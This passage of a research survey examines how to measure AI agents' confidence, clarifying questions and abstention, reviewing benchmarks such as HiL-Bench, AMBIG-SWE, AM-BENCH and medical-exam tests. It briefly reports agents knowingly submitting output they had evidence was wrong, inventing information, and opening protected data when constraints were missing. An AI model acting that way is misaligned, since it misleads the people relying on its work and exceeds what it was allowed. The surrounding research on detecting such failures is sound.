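| Expert rating | Works on tasks that no program can check | Subjective and usually coarse |
| A quantity in the task itself, as in LifeEval | Precise and fixed in advance | Few real tasks have one |

Repeated runs come closest to showing what an operator wants to know, but a small number of runs can be misleading. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail eight runs out of eight about 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), which makes the task look impossible.

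Measuring difficulty and overconfidence on the same runs also brings back the luck artefact, because a lucky success makes the task look easier and the agent look less overconfident. One remedy is to sort the tasks by difficulty using half the runs and examine confidence in the other half.

How long a task takes a person depends on who does it. A developer who knows the code may need an hour for a repair that takes a newcomer a day. Some long tasks are also tedious rather than difficult. Michael and colleagues note that models can easily do tasks that are hard for people, yet do poorly on everyday ones.

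They also point out that a rating depends on who gives it, and that using a language model as the rater introduces the model's biases. If the agent rates difficulty itself, the measure is hardly independent. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff remarked that, intuitively, an easy question is just one to which we would give a high probability, so an agent asked about difficulty may only be restating its confidence.

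### Pooled and within-task comparison

Comparing several attempts at the same task avoids the need to measure difficulty. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task, stating 0.9 confidence each time, and succeeds in nine. It then makes ten attempts at a hard task, stating 0.4 confidence each time, and succeeds in one.

Pooling the runs gives ten successes and ten failures, or 100 pairs:

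- The nine easy successes each score above the nine hard failures, for 81 points.
- The nine easy successes each tie with the one easy failure, for 4.5 points.
- The one hard success ties with the nine hard failures, for 4.5 points.
- The one hard success scores below the one easy failure, for 0 points.

The total is 90, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each task, every success ties with every failure, so the AUROC is only 0.50. The agent's confidence can be used to tell the hard task from the easy one, but not to pick out the bad attempts at either. Accepting only runs with confidence above 0.5 would raise the share of correct work from 50% to 90%, but it would also accept the one failed easy run and reject the one successful hard run. Lowering the hard task's confidence from 0.4 to 0.1 would make the agent perfectly calibrated without changing any of these results.

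The reverse can also happen. A second agent, with the same outcomes, ranks attempts perfectly within each task but gives higher numbers to the hard task:

| | Confidence on the easy task (successes / failure) | Confidence on the hard task (success / failures) | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Second agent | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

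An operator who looked only at the pooled figure would discard the second agent's confidence, even though it always picks out the right attempt.

Kaddour and colleagues ran each model once per task, so even their low AUROC for finished patches is pooled across tasks and may partly reflect models recognising hard tasks. Li and colleagues came closer to a within-task comparison by grouping questions by success rate, and confidence late in the run was still informative within the groups. If premature confidence does grow with difficulty, commitment measures may also partly reflect how hard the task is rather than how good the attempt is.

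### Training an agent to predict its own failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, by Ashutosh Hathidara (October 2026), applies this distinction to an agent that states its chance of eventual success at every step. It uses four versions of AUROC, which differ in the steps they compare:

| Version | What it compares | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed one | Easy tasks, good attempts, or position in the run |
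| Between-task | The same steps, each scored by its task's mean confidence | Easy tasks |
| Within-task | Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Good attempts, or position in the run |
| Depth-matched | Attempts at the same task, at the same step number | Good attempts only |

A step's position matters because successful runs tend to be shorter, so a late step is more likely to come from a failed run. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text form, a rule that ranked early steps above late ones, without using any information from the agent, had a pooled AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the untrained agent's own confidence. When Hathidara compared only the first three steps, the rule's AUROC fell to 0.50.

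The training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made six attempts at each task. The final outcome of an attempt, Y (1 for success, 0 for failure), became the label for all its steps. Each stated confidence c then earned a reward:

Reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This reward is 1 minus the Brier score for a single forecast, and honest probabilities maximise it on average. If the true chance is 20%, stating 20% earns an average of 0.84, while stating 90% earns 0.35. The method then favours steps that earned more than the average for the six attempts. It also rewards completing the task and stating confidence in the required format. An extra term affects how widely the confidence values spread.

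Hathidara trained four variants on live ALFWorld tasks. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of tasks. Much of the improvement came from learning the low base rate of success, since mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16% and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs.

The AUROC figures show what else the agent learned:

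| Comparison | Before training | After training, four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Depth-matched, all steps | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

The pooled score rose in all four variants, but neither of the measures that remove the effect of task difficulty improved significantly, and no variant met the within-task criterion Hathidara had set in advance. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but no better at recognising which attempts were failing.

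Even the gain in recognising tasks was modest, since only one variant's between-task score rose significantly. The agent mainly learned to recognise hard tasks sooner. In one check before training, it stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step on all 64 tasks and began to separate easy tasks from hard ones only after seeing the result of an action. After training, the pooled AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to 0.64–0.70. If an operator had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, about 35–36% of those attempts would have succeeded with or without training.

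The training method may favour this result. When all six attempts at a task fail, every step has the same label, so the agent can learn that the task is hard but not what distinguishes a good attempt. It can learn that only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail. Such tasks were also scarce in the evaluation. The within-task comparisons before and after training used only 7 to 13 tasks, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected.

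The result on TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, is more encouraging but uncertain. On the same tasks before and after training, within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but did not rise over the whole run. The overall within-task score for the first three steps stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 with or without training, and a control experiment did not establish that the confidence reward caused the gain. Hathidara also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, but too few tasks had both successful and failed attempts for a within-task comparison. It is still unknown whether much stronger agents can learn to recognise their failing attempts.

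### What trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar questions

Training may also teach a model less about its errors than the scores suggest. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten small models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, then tested the models on topics left out of training.

They compared each prediction with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency is how strongly the model favours any one option, right or wrong:

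Consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities. H is 0 when one option has all the probability and log M when the probability is spread evenly. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88, but if the favoured option is wrong, its accuracy is 0.01.

The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from almost zero (r = 0.04) before training to 0.73 afterwards. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the models were asked to state their confidence as a number before training, whereas afterwards a small classifier estimated it from their internal state.

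The trained signal followed accuracy more closely than consistency only near the training material. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic and tested on closely related problems, its confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained on medical questions and tested on other medical specialties, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues gave them medical or general science questions.

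This matters most when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. On many such medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence was far too high and never fell below 25%, the score for guessing among four options. Yax and colleagues argue that a model's false beliefs can be as firm as its true ones, so the error may be undetectable from inside the model.

The experiment used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that answered without reasoning, so it doesn't show what a trained agent would do on long tasks. It also can't test whether confidence distinguishes one attempt at a question from another, because the model makes its prediction about the question as a whole, before answering. Hathidara tested the trained agent on new tasks of the same kind as its training tasks. If agents resemble the smaller models in the experiment, their confidence may follow accuracy less closely on other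 kinds of tasks.

Consistent errors are not rare. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three further attempts. All three further attempts repeated the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The models' stated confidence, obtained without special training, had a pooled AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement between attempts. Stated confidence can therefore contain information that consistency lacks, at least on short factual questions. However, 17 errors are too few to estimate how often it would expose a repeated mistake.

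## Reading an agent's clarifying questions

An agent can also reveal doubt before anyone asks it for a confidence percentage, by stopping to ask the user a question. The number of questions is easy to count in a log, but it depends on whether the instructions lack something, whether the agent notices, and whether its question gets the missing information. A run without questions is not necessarily a sign of premature confidence, since the agent may have had complete instructions or may have overlooked a gap. An agent that asks ten questions may have found ten gaps, or it may have asked about things it could have looked up.

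### When silence is a warning

A task is underspecified when its instructions omit something the agent needs to do it correctly, or leave it ambiguous. Asking no clarifying questions is a bad sign only on such tasks. In an invented example, an agent works on 100 tasks, 20 of them underspecified, and the user answers every question it asks.

| | Successes when the agent asked | Successes when it stayed silent |
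|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions (80 tasks) | 7 of 10 | 49 of 70 |
| Underspecified (20 tasks) | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| All tasks | 13 of 20 (65%) | 50 of 80 (62.5%) |

On the underspecified tasks, the agent succeeds six times as often when it asks a question. Across the whole batch, its success rate is almost the same whether or not it asks, because most of the silent runs were on fully specified tasks. An operator who reviewed all 80 silent runs would find 30 failures, only nine of them on underspecified tasks. The operator therefore needs separate evidence that a task is missing information before treating silence as a warning.

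### Telling complete instructions from incomplete ones

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents notice gaps in their instructions. It used the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had judged sufficiently detailed. GPT-4o wrote a short version of each report that left out most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Each agent received either the original or the short version and could ask questions. A perfect agent would ask about every short version and none of the originals.

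The researchers also varied the prompt. The neutral version told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate version told it to check that it had everything it needed, and the strong version told it that questions were critical to success. Each cell below gives the share of complete reports on which the model asked needlessly, then the share of short reports on which it failed to ask.

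| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked clarifying questions, and Llama asked them almost every time when encouraged to, so users could learn little about their instructions from either model's behaviour. DeepSeek-v2 asked less often as the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. One sentence in the prompt can therefore change a model's question rate more than the clarity of the instructions does.

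These rates also show how much an operator can learn from silence. Suppose half of all tasks have a gap. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 stays silent on 44% of the tasks with a gap and 92% of the complete ones, so:

P(gap | silence) = (0.5 × 0.44) / (0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.92) = 0.32

If a model can partly tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, its asking no questions is mild evidence that the instructions are complete. When half of tasks have a gap in their instructions, this silence lowers the chance of a gap from 50% to 32%, and when only 10% do, it lowers the chance to 5%. Silence from Qwen 3 Coder is no evidence either way.

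A question from Claude Sonnet 4 is more informative, but how informative also depends on how many tasks have gaps. If 10% of tasks have a gap, 44% of the runs in which the model asks will involve one. The other 56% will be needless interruptions, even though the model asks on only 8% of complete tasks.

The test was probably easier than real work in one respect, because the short reports left out more than real users' vague reports usually do. The researchers also looked for questions only in the first three turns, so they would have missed an agent that explored longer before asking. Newer models have replaced all six models tested, and the improvement from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4 shows how much the results depend on the model.

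### Gaps that appear during the work

Many gaps are not visible in the instructions. Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench around such cases. Half of its tasks are software repairs and half are database questions, and each contains three to five "blockers", or separate pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. One database question is about "quick pit stops" in motor racing but doesn't define how short a quick stop is. Agents can rarely guess the missing information, since models without a tool for asking questions passed at most 5% of the tasks.

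Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could ask questions but not look at the database, and 61% when it had access. Someone who checked only the instructions before the run would probably miss most of these blockers too.

The agent's questions go to a second model, which holds a list of the blockers. If a question targets one of them, the second model returns the missing information. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The benchmark then computes a score called Ask-F1:

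- Precision = relevant questions / all questions asked
- Recall = blockers resolved / all blockers in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks four questions and resolves three blockers has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/5, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four blockers has a higher recall, 0.80, but a precision of only 0.08. Its Ask-F1 is 0.15, whereas a plain average of precision and recall would be 0.44. An agent that asks only one question and resolves one blocker has an Ask-F1 of 0.33.

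The table shows results for the four models in the main experiment, published in April 2026. Success means at least one of three attempts passed.

| Model and task type | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 1.0 | 55% | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 1.7 | 54% | 23% | 32% |
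| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 6.6 | 36% | 59% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 4.5 | 54% | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, repairs | 67% | 2% | 1.5 | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4, repairs | 67% | 1% | 1.8 | 52% | 27% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, repairs | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, repairs | 69% | 9% | 4.7 | 26% | 35% | 30% |

Success fell sharply for every model, partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers in a database task, it would resolve all four about 14% of the time (0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14). It would then succeed at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, close to the 39% that Trinh and colleagues observed. An agent that asks several sensible questions can therefore still fail because it didn't ask about one blocker.

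The number of questions a model asked was a poor guide to how many blockers it resolved. On repairs, Claude asked 4.7 questions per task and Gemini asked 2.7, yet they resolved about the same share of blockers. On database tasks, Gemini asked more questions than Claude and resolved slightly fewer blockers.

These results also go out of date quickly. On the benchmark's fuller leaderboard, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the repairs when it had to ask, up from 1% for GPT-5.4, and recall rose from 27% to 55%.

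Noticing a gap and asking about it were separate abilities. Trinh and colleagues had another model classify the failed runs. In 20 of Claude's failed database runs, the classifier found that the agent had pursued the wrong goal, invented information or knowingly submitted bad output. In eight of those, the agent had explicit evidence that its output was wrong but submitted it when it could have asked. Counting questions would not reveal that doubt, but reading the full trajectory might. The GPT models more often failed earlier, by forming a wrong belief and reasoning from it without noticing that anything was missing.

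### Questions that get useful answers

In a second experiment on the shortened bug reports, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agent to ask questions. Every model did significantly better than with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of what it had been with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B's was 54%.

Asking more questions did not reliably get an agent more information. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions when asking was optional, but averaged 6.0 when it was required, compared with 4.0 for Claude Sonnet 4. The two models gained about the same amount of information, measured by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of what the agent had been told. Claude usually explored the code first and asked only about what it could not find there, while Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, including about details it could have found in the code.

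An agent can also fail to use a helpful answer. When the simulated user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, it often searched the code again and found the same files itself. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from their questions, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the tasks and Haiku solved 26.8%.

Some clarifying questions fail because the user can't answer them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) compared questions whose answers were in the full bug report with questions whose answers were not. The answerable ones tended to be about things a user can see, such as the web address in an error message. The person who reported the bug might be unable to answer a question about the internal state of a cache manager, even if the question was highly relevant.

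They used these findings to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks questions before a separate agent begins the repair. Training rewarded questions that sought useful information and that a user could answer. With CLARITI's questions, the repair agent solved 36.8% of the tasks, about the same as with GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. A drop in questions after a system update could therefore mean that the agent has become overconfident or that it now chooses its questions better.

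### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained a single model both to find gaps and to do the work. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks for each type of work. The reward for a run was:

Reward = 0.3 × (relevant questions) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + share of blockers found

The agent above that resolved three of five blockers with four questions would get a reward of 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.4. The agent that asked 50 questions would get 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, and an agent that asked nothing would get 0.

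The reward favours asking even when a question will probably be irrelevant. On a task with five blockers, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 for the question itself and 0.2 for increasing the share of blockers found, while a miss subtracts 0.1. If q is the chance that a question finds a new blocker, asking raises the expected reward when 0.5q > 0.1(1 − q), or q > 1/6.

After training, precision, recall and task success all improved on the test tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software repairs, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognise what it could not work out for itself.

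However, every task in the benchmark has several gaps, so the model never had to learn when not to ask. The experiment doesn't show how often the trained model would interrupt a user whose instructions were complete. The reward also depends on the questions and not on the finished work, which could train a model to ask merely to look careful.

### Why question rates differ between systems

A model's harness, the software that assembles the text it sees and runs its tools, also affects how often the model asks clarifying questions. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or compiling a sales report. Each task had a complete version and six underspecified ones, in which the goal, the context (information such as which data source to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may access or change)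 were either ambiguous or missing. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

Huang and colleagues scored completion and compliance separately. A run complied if it broke none of the rules in the complete version of the task, including any the agent had not seen.

| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
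| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents asked a question in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, averaged over the six underspecified versions, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. Rates for the five models ranged from 6.8% to 18.2%. The standard deviation was 7.4 percentage points across harnesses and 3.9 across models.

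NullClaw accounts for almost all of the variation between harnesses. Without it, the standard deviation across harnesses falls to 0.9 points, compared with 2.7 across models. The experiment therefore shows that one harness can change question rates a great deal, but not that harnesses generally matter more than models.

The effect also depended on which model was paired with which harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% of its runs in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw. Comparing DeepSeek in one harness with GPT in the other could make either model look more cautious, depending on which harness each used. Raw question counts are therefore comparable only when the model, the harness and the kind of task stay the same.

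### Rules the agent never sees

Agents asked least when constraints were unclear, and the resulting failures were hard to see from the output because the agents usually finished the job. When constraints were ambiguous or missing, completion averaged only 2 points lower than with complete instructions, but compliance averaged 73 points lower. In one access-log task, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced identical reports whether or not it had opened secret material.

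The wording of the tasks probably made this fall larger. In the complete version of a meeting-scheduling task, the instructions prohibited access to protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warned that these contained private data. The version with missing constraints removed the prohibition and the warnings, and told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the files therefore broke a rule it had never seen and that its instructions seemed to contradict.

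An agent's failure to ask questions in these runs is thus weak evidence of overconfidence, since it had little reason to suspect a gap. A missing goal is much easier to notice, which may be why agents asked questions roughly six times as often when the goal was missing. Operators have to state access rules or enforce them through permissions, because an agent's questions are unlikely to reveal that a rule is missing.

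Huang and colleagues also estimated how much these questions could have helped. Nobody answered the agents during the experiment, so for each run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. With missing goals, the estimated share of runs that both completed the task and complied rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. With missing constraints, it rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because so few agents had asked. These estimates assume that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as if it had known from the start.

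### When the answer arrives

That assumption may be too generous if the agent asks late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing by supplying the missing information themselves instead of waiting for the agent to ask. They took 84 underspecified tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (which tests the use of software tools), TheAgentCompany (which simulates office work) and SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic message, worded as an afterthought from the user, gave the agent the missing information at one of five points. Each point was a percentage of the average number of actions the same model took with complete instructions.

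The figures below are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information and benchmark | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input data, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
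| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal 10% of the way through the run raised success from 0.40 to 0.78, almost as high as with complete instructions. Most of the benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. Clarifying which data to use helped less early in the run, but its benefit faded more slowly.

Gulati and colleagues explain this by how much of the work already depends on the missing information. If V(t) is the benefit of an answer at time t and C(t) is the share of actions so far that depend on it, then:

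V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Suppose answering the agent's question at the start would have added 40 points, and three-quarters of the agent's actions so far depend on the answer. Answering it now can then add at most 10 points. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

That assumption often fails in software repair, where an agent can rewrite a patch. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents had a success rate of 0.71 when the goal was clarified 90% of the way through the run, compared with 0.46 when it was never clarified. This contradicts Gulati and colleagues' claim in their summary that information supplied after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no information. However, some of these repairs took a fully informed agent only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes late answers look better than they were. On TheAgentCompany, agents failed so often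 even with complete instructions that timing could hardly affect the results.

The sharp fall on MCP-Atlas is based on just 18 combinations of task and model. It is good evidence that timing can matter a lot, but the 10% mark is not a general deadline.

In a separate experiment, the agents decided for themselves whether to ask clarifying questions. Three models each completed 100 sessions on underspecified tasks from TheAgentCompany, with a simulated user ready to answer.

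| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not given |

When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask questions, it was typically near the middle of the run. On a task like those in MCP-Atlas, a question about the goal would be late by then, but one about input data could still be useful. GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude and succeeded less often, but this doesn't show that asking makes success less likely, because the models differ in many other ways and both rarely succeeded.

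### More questions on complex tasks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 real interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on tasks of minimal complexity.

This result compares how often Claude Code asked questions on hard and easy tasks. It is easy to confuse with another Anthropic finding, that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Anthropic's later post *Trustworthy agents* repeats the comparison between hard and easy tasks and adds that users interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones.

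Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It adds that the numbers may be affected by features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan for approval before starting. Complex tasks probably also contain more decisions and gaps, so an agent that noticed the same fraction of gaps on every task would still ask more questions on complex ones.

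In a sample of turns, Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13% of stops. Claude sorted the stops into these groups, so the shares are approximate. Because agents stop for such different reasons, an operator should separate questions by purpose before counting them.

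The data also don't connect questions to results, so they can't show whether runs without questions were more likely to be wrong on equally difficult tasks.

### Whether questions predict errors in individual outputs

None of these studies establishes that a run with fewer questions is more likely to contain an error. HiL-Bench comes close, but only because every task in it has gaps that the agent can't fill by guessing, so an agent that asks nothing is almost certain to fail. That link would be much weaker in ordinary work, where many tasks have no gaps and an agent can often guess correctly.

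In AM-Bench's data on individual runs, the relationship is reversed. Huang and colleagues report how often runs with a question failed, meaning that the agent did not complete the task or did not comply. The failure rate for runs without a question can be calculated from that figure, the overall failure rate and the share of runs with a question.

| Version of the task | Failure rate when the agent asked | Failure rate when it stayed silent |
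|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 88% | 73% |
| Missing goal | 95% | 84% |
| Ambiguous context | 84% | 71% |
| Missing context | 90% | 79% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 90% | 65% |
| Missing constraints | 100% | 100% |

Runs in which the agent asked a question failed more often than other runs in five of the six versions, and equally often in the sixth. The main reason is probably that nobody replied. In one run with a missing goal, GLM-5.3 inspected a permissions policy, asked what configuration the user wanted, and changed nothing. That was sensible, but the run counts as a failure because the task remained unfinished. Cautious runs would also look bad to an operator who leaves questions unanswered. The figures also pool 48 tasks and 20 systems, so they partly reflect which tasks and systems produced the most questions.

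The closest evidence from runs in which users answered the agents' questions is in the second Ambig-SWE experiment, and it concerns what the agents asked rather than how many questions they asked. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks on which the user told it which files to change, and 38% of the others. The other models except Qwen 3 Coder also did better with this information. But the agents chose when to ask for it, and it could have been more useful on some tasks than others, so asking may not have caused the difference.

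A proper test would run one model in one harness many times on complete and underspecified versions of each task, with a user who answers questions. Researchers could then compare runs where the model asked questions with runs where it didn't, within the same version of the same task. If not asking predicts error, the runs without questions should fail more often than the others on the underspecified versions, but no more often on the complete ones.

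## Checking whether an agent declines when it should

An agent that lacks something it needs and has nobody to ask can still abstain, which means declining to answer or to finish a task because the chance of error is too high. The acceptable chance of error depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so a test of abstention has to start by putting a number on that difference.

### The abstention rule

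Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected score of:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

This is above zero only when p > k/(1 + k), so an agent should answer above that threshold and decline below it. With k = 0, the threshold is 0, so even a wild guess is better than declining. With k = 3, it takes three right answers to make up for one wrong one, so the threshold is 75%. The paid contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered had k = 1, so the threshold was 50%.

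Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than declining to answer. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where an agent that submits a bad patch scores the same as one that admits it has no fix.

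In an invented example, two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. One model declines those 40, while the other guesses.

| Loss for a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 60 | 70 |
| k = 3 | 60 | −20 |

A developer who trained or selected models by the first row would end up with the guesser. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions of existing benchmarks and deducting t/(1 − t) points for errors, which is the same rule solved for the penalty. (For a threshold of 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Testers could then check whether a model declines more often as the stated threshold rises.

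The argument shows what a test-taker who wants the highest score should do, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmark scoring. The rule also works only if the agent estimates p well. An agent that puts its chance of being right at 90% when it is really 40% will answer at k = 3 even if it applies the rule perfectly. An agent can therefore fail to decline because its estimate is wrong or because its threshold is too low, and the two problems need different remedies.

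### Medical questions with the right option removed

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested whether five models would abstain when an exam question had no right answer. They used 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set, shuffled the questions, and told the models to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate.

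They also gave the models two sets of open-ended questions: 861 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with marking criteria written by physicians, and 191 requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers.

Each cell below gives the rate of premature answers, first with the ordinary prompt and then with a safety prompt. For the exam questions, the rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model chose an option.

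| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81% / 65% | 78% / 53% | 55% / 48% | 64% / 42% | 75% / 29% |
| AfriMed-QA | 82% / 66% | 74% / 48% | 53% / 45% | 68% / 47% | 73% / 34% |
| HealthBench | 25% / 19% | 45% / 38% | 34% / 28% | 21% / 16% | 24% / 16% |
| Adversarial requests | 59% / 51% | 91% / 82% | 77% / 62% | 74% / 54% | 90% / 76% |

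With the ordinary prompt, the models chose an option on about 70% of the unanswerable exam questions. At that rate, even a model that got every intact question right would be wrong on 41% of the questions it answered.

The safety prompt for the exam questions told models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. With this prompt, the average rate of false answers fell to about 48%. Grok 3 improved most but also got fewer of the intact questions right. For the other four models, the rate of false answers fell by about 18 points, while accuracy on the intact questions fell by only 1 point. Most of their extra refusals were therefore on questions without a right answer, so these models had some ability to recognise such questions that they weren't using without the prompt.

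The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes an earlier experiment in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by only 8.8 points, yet in the later study it chose a wrong option on 78% of the altered MedQA questions. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different prompts and questions, but it suggests that the model can often reject every other option when "None of the other answers" is listed, but not when it has to decline to answer. Other models had more trouble even with that option listed, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 36.8 points.

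### What removing the option tests

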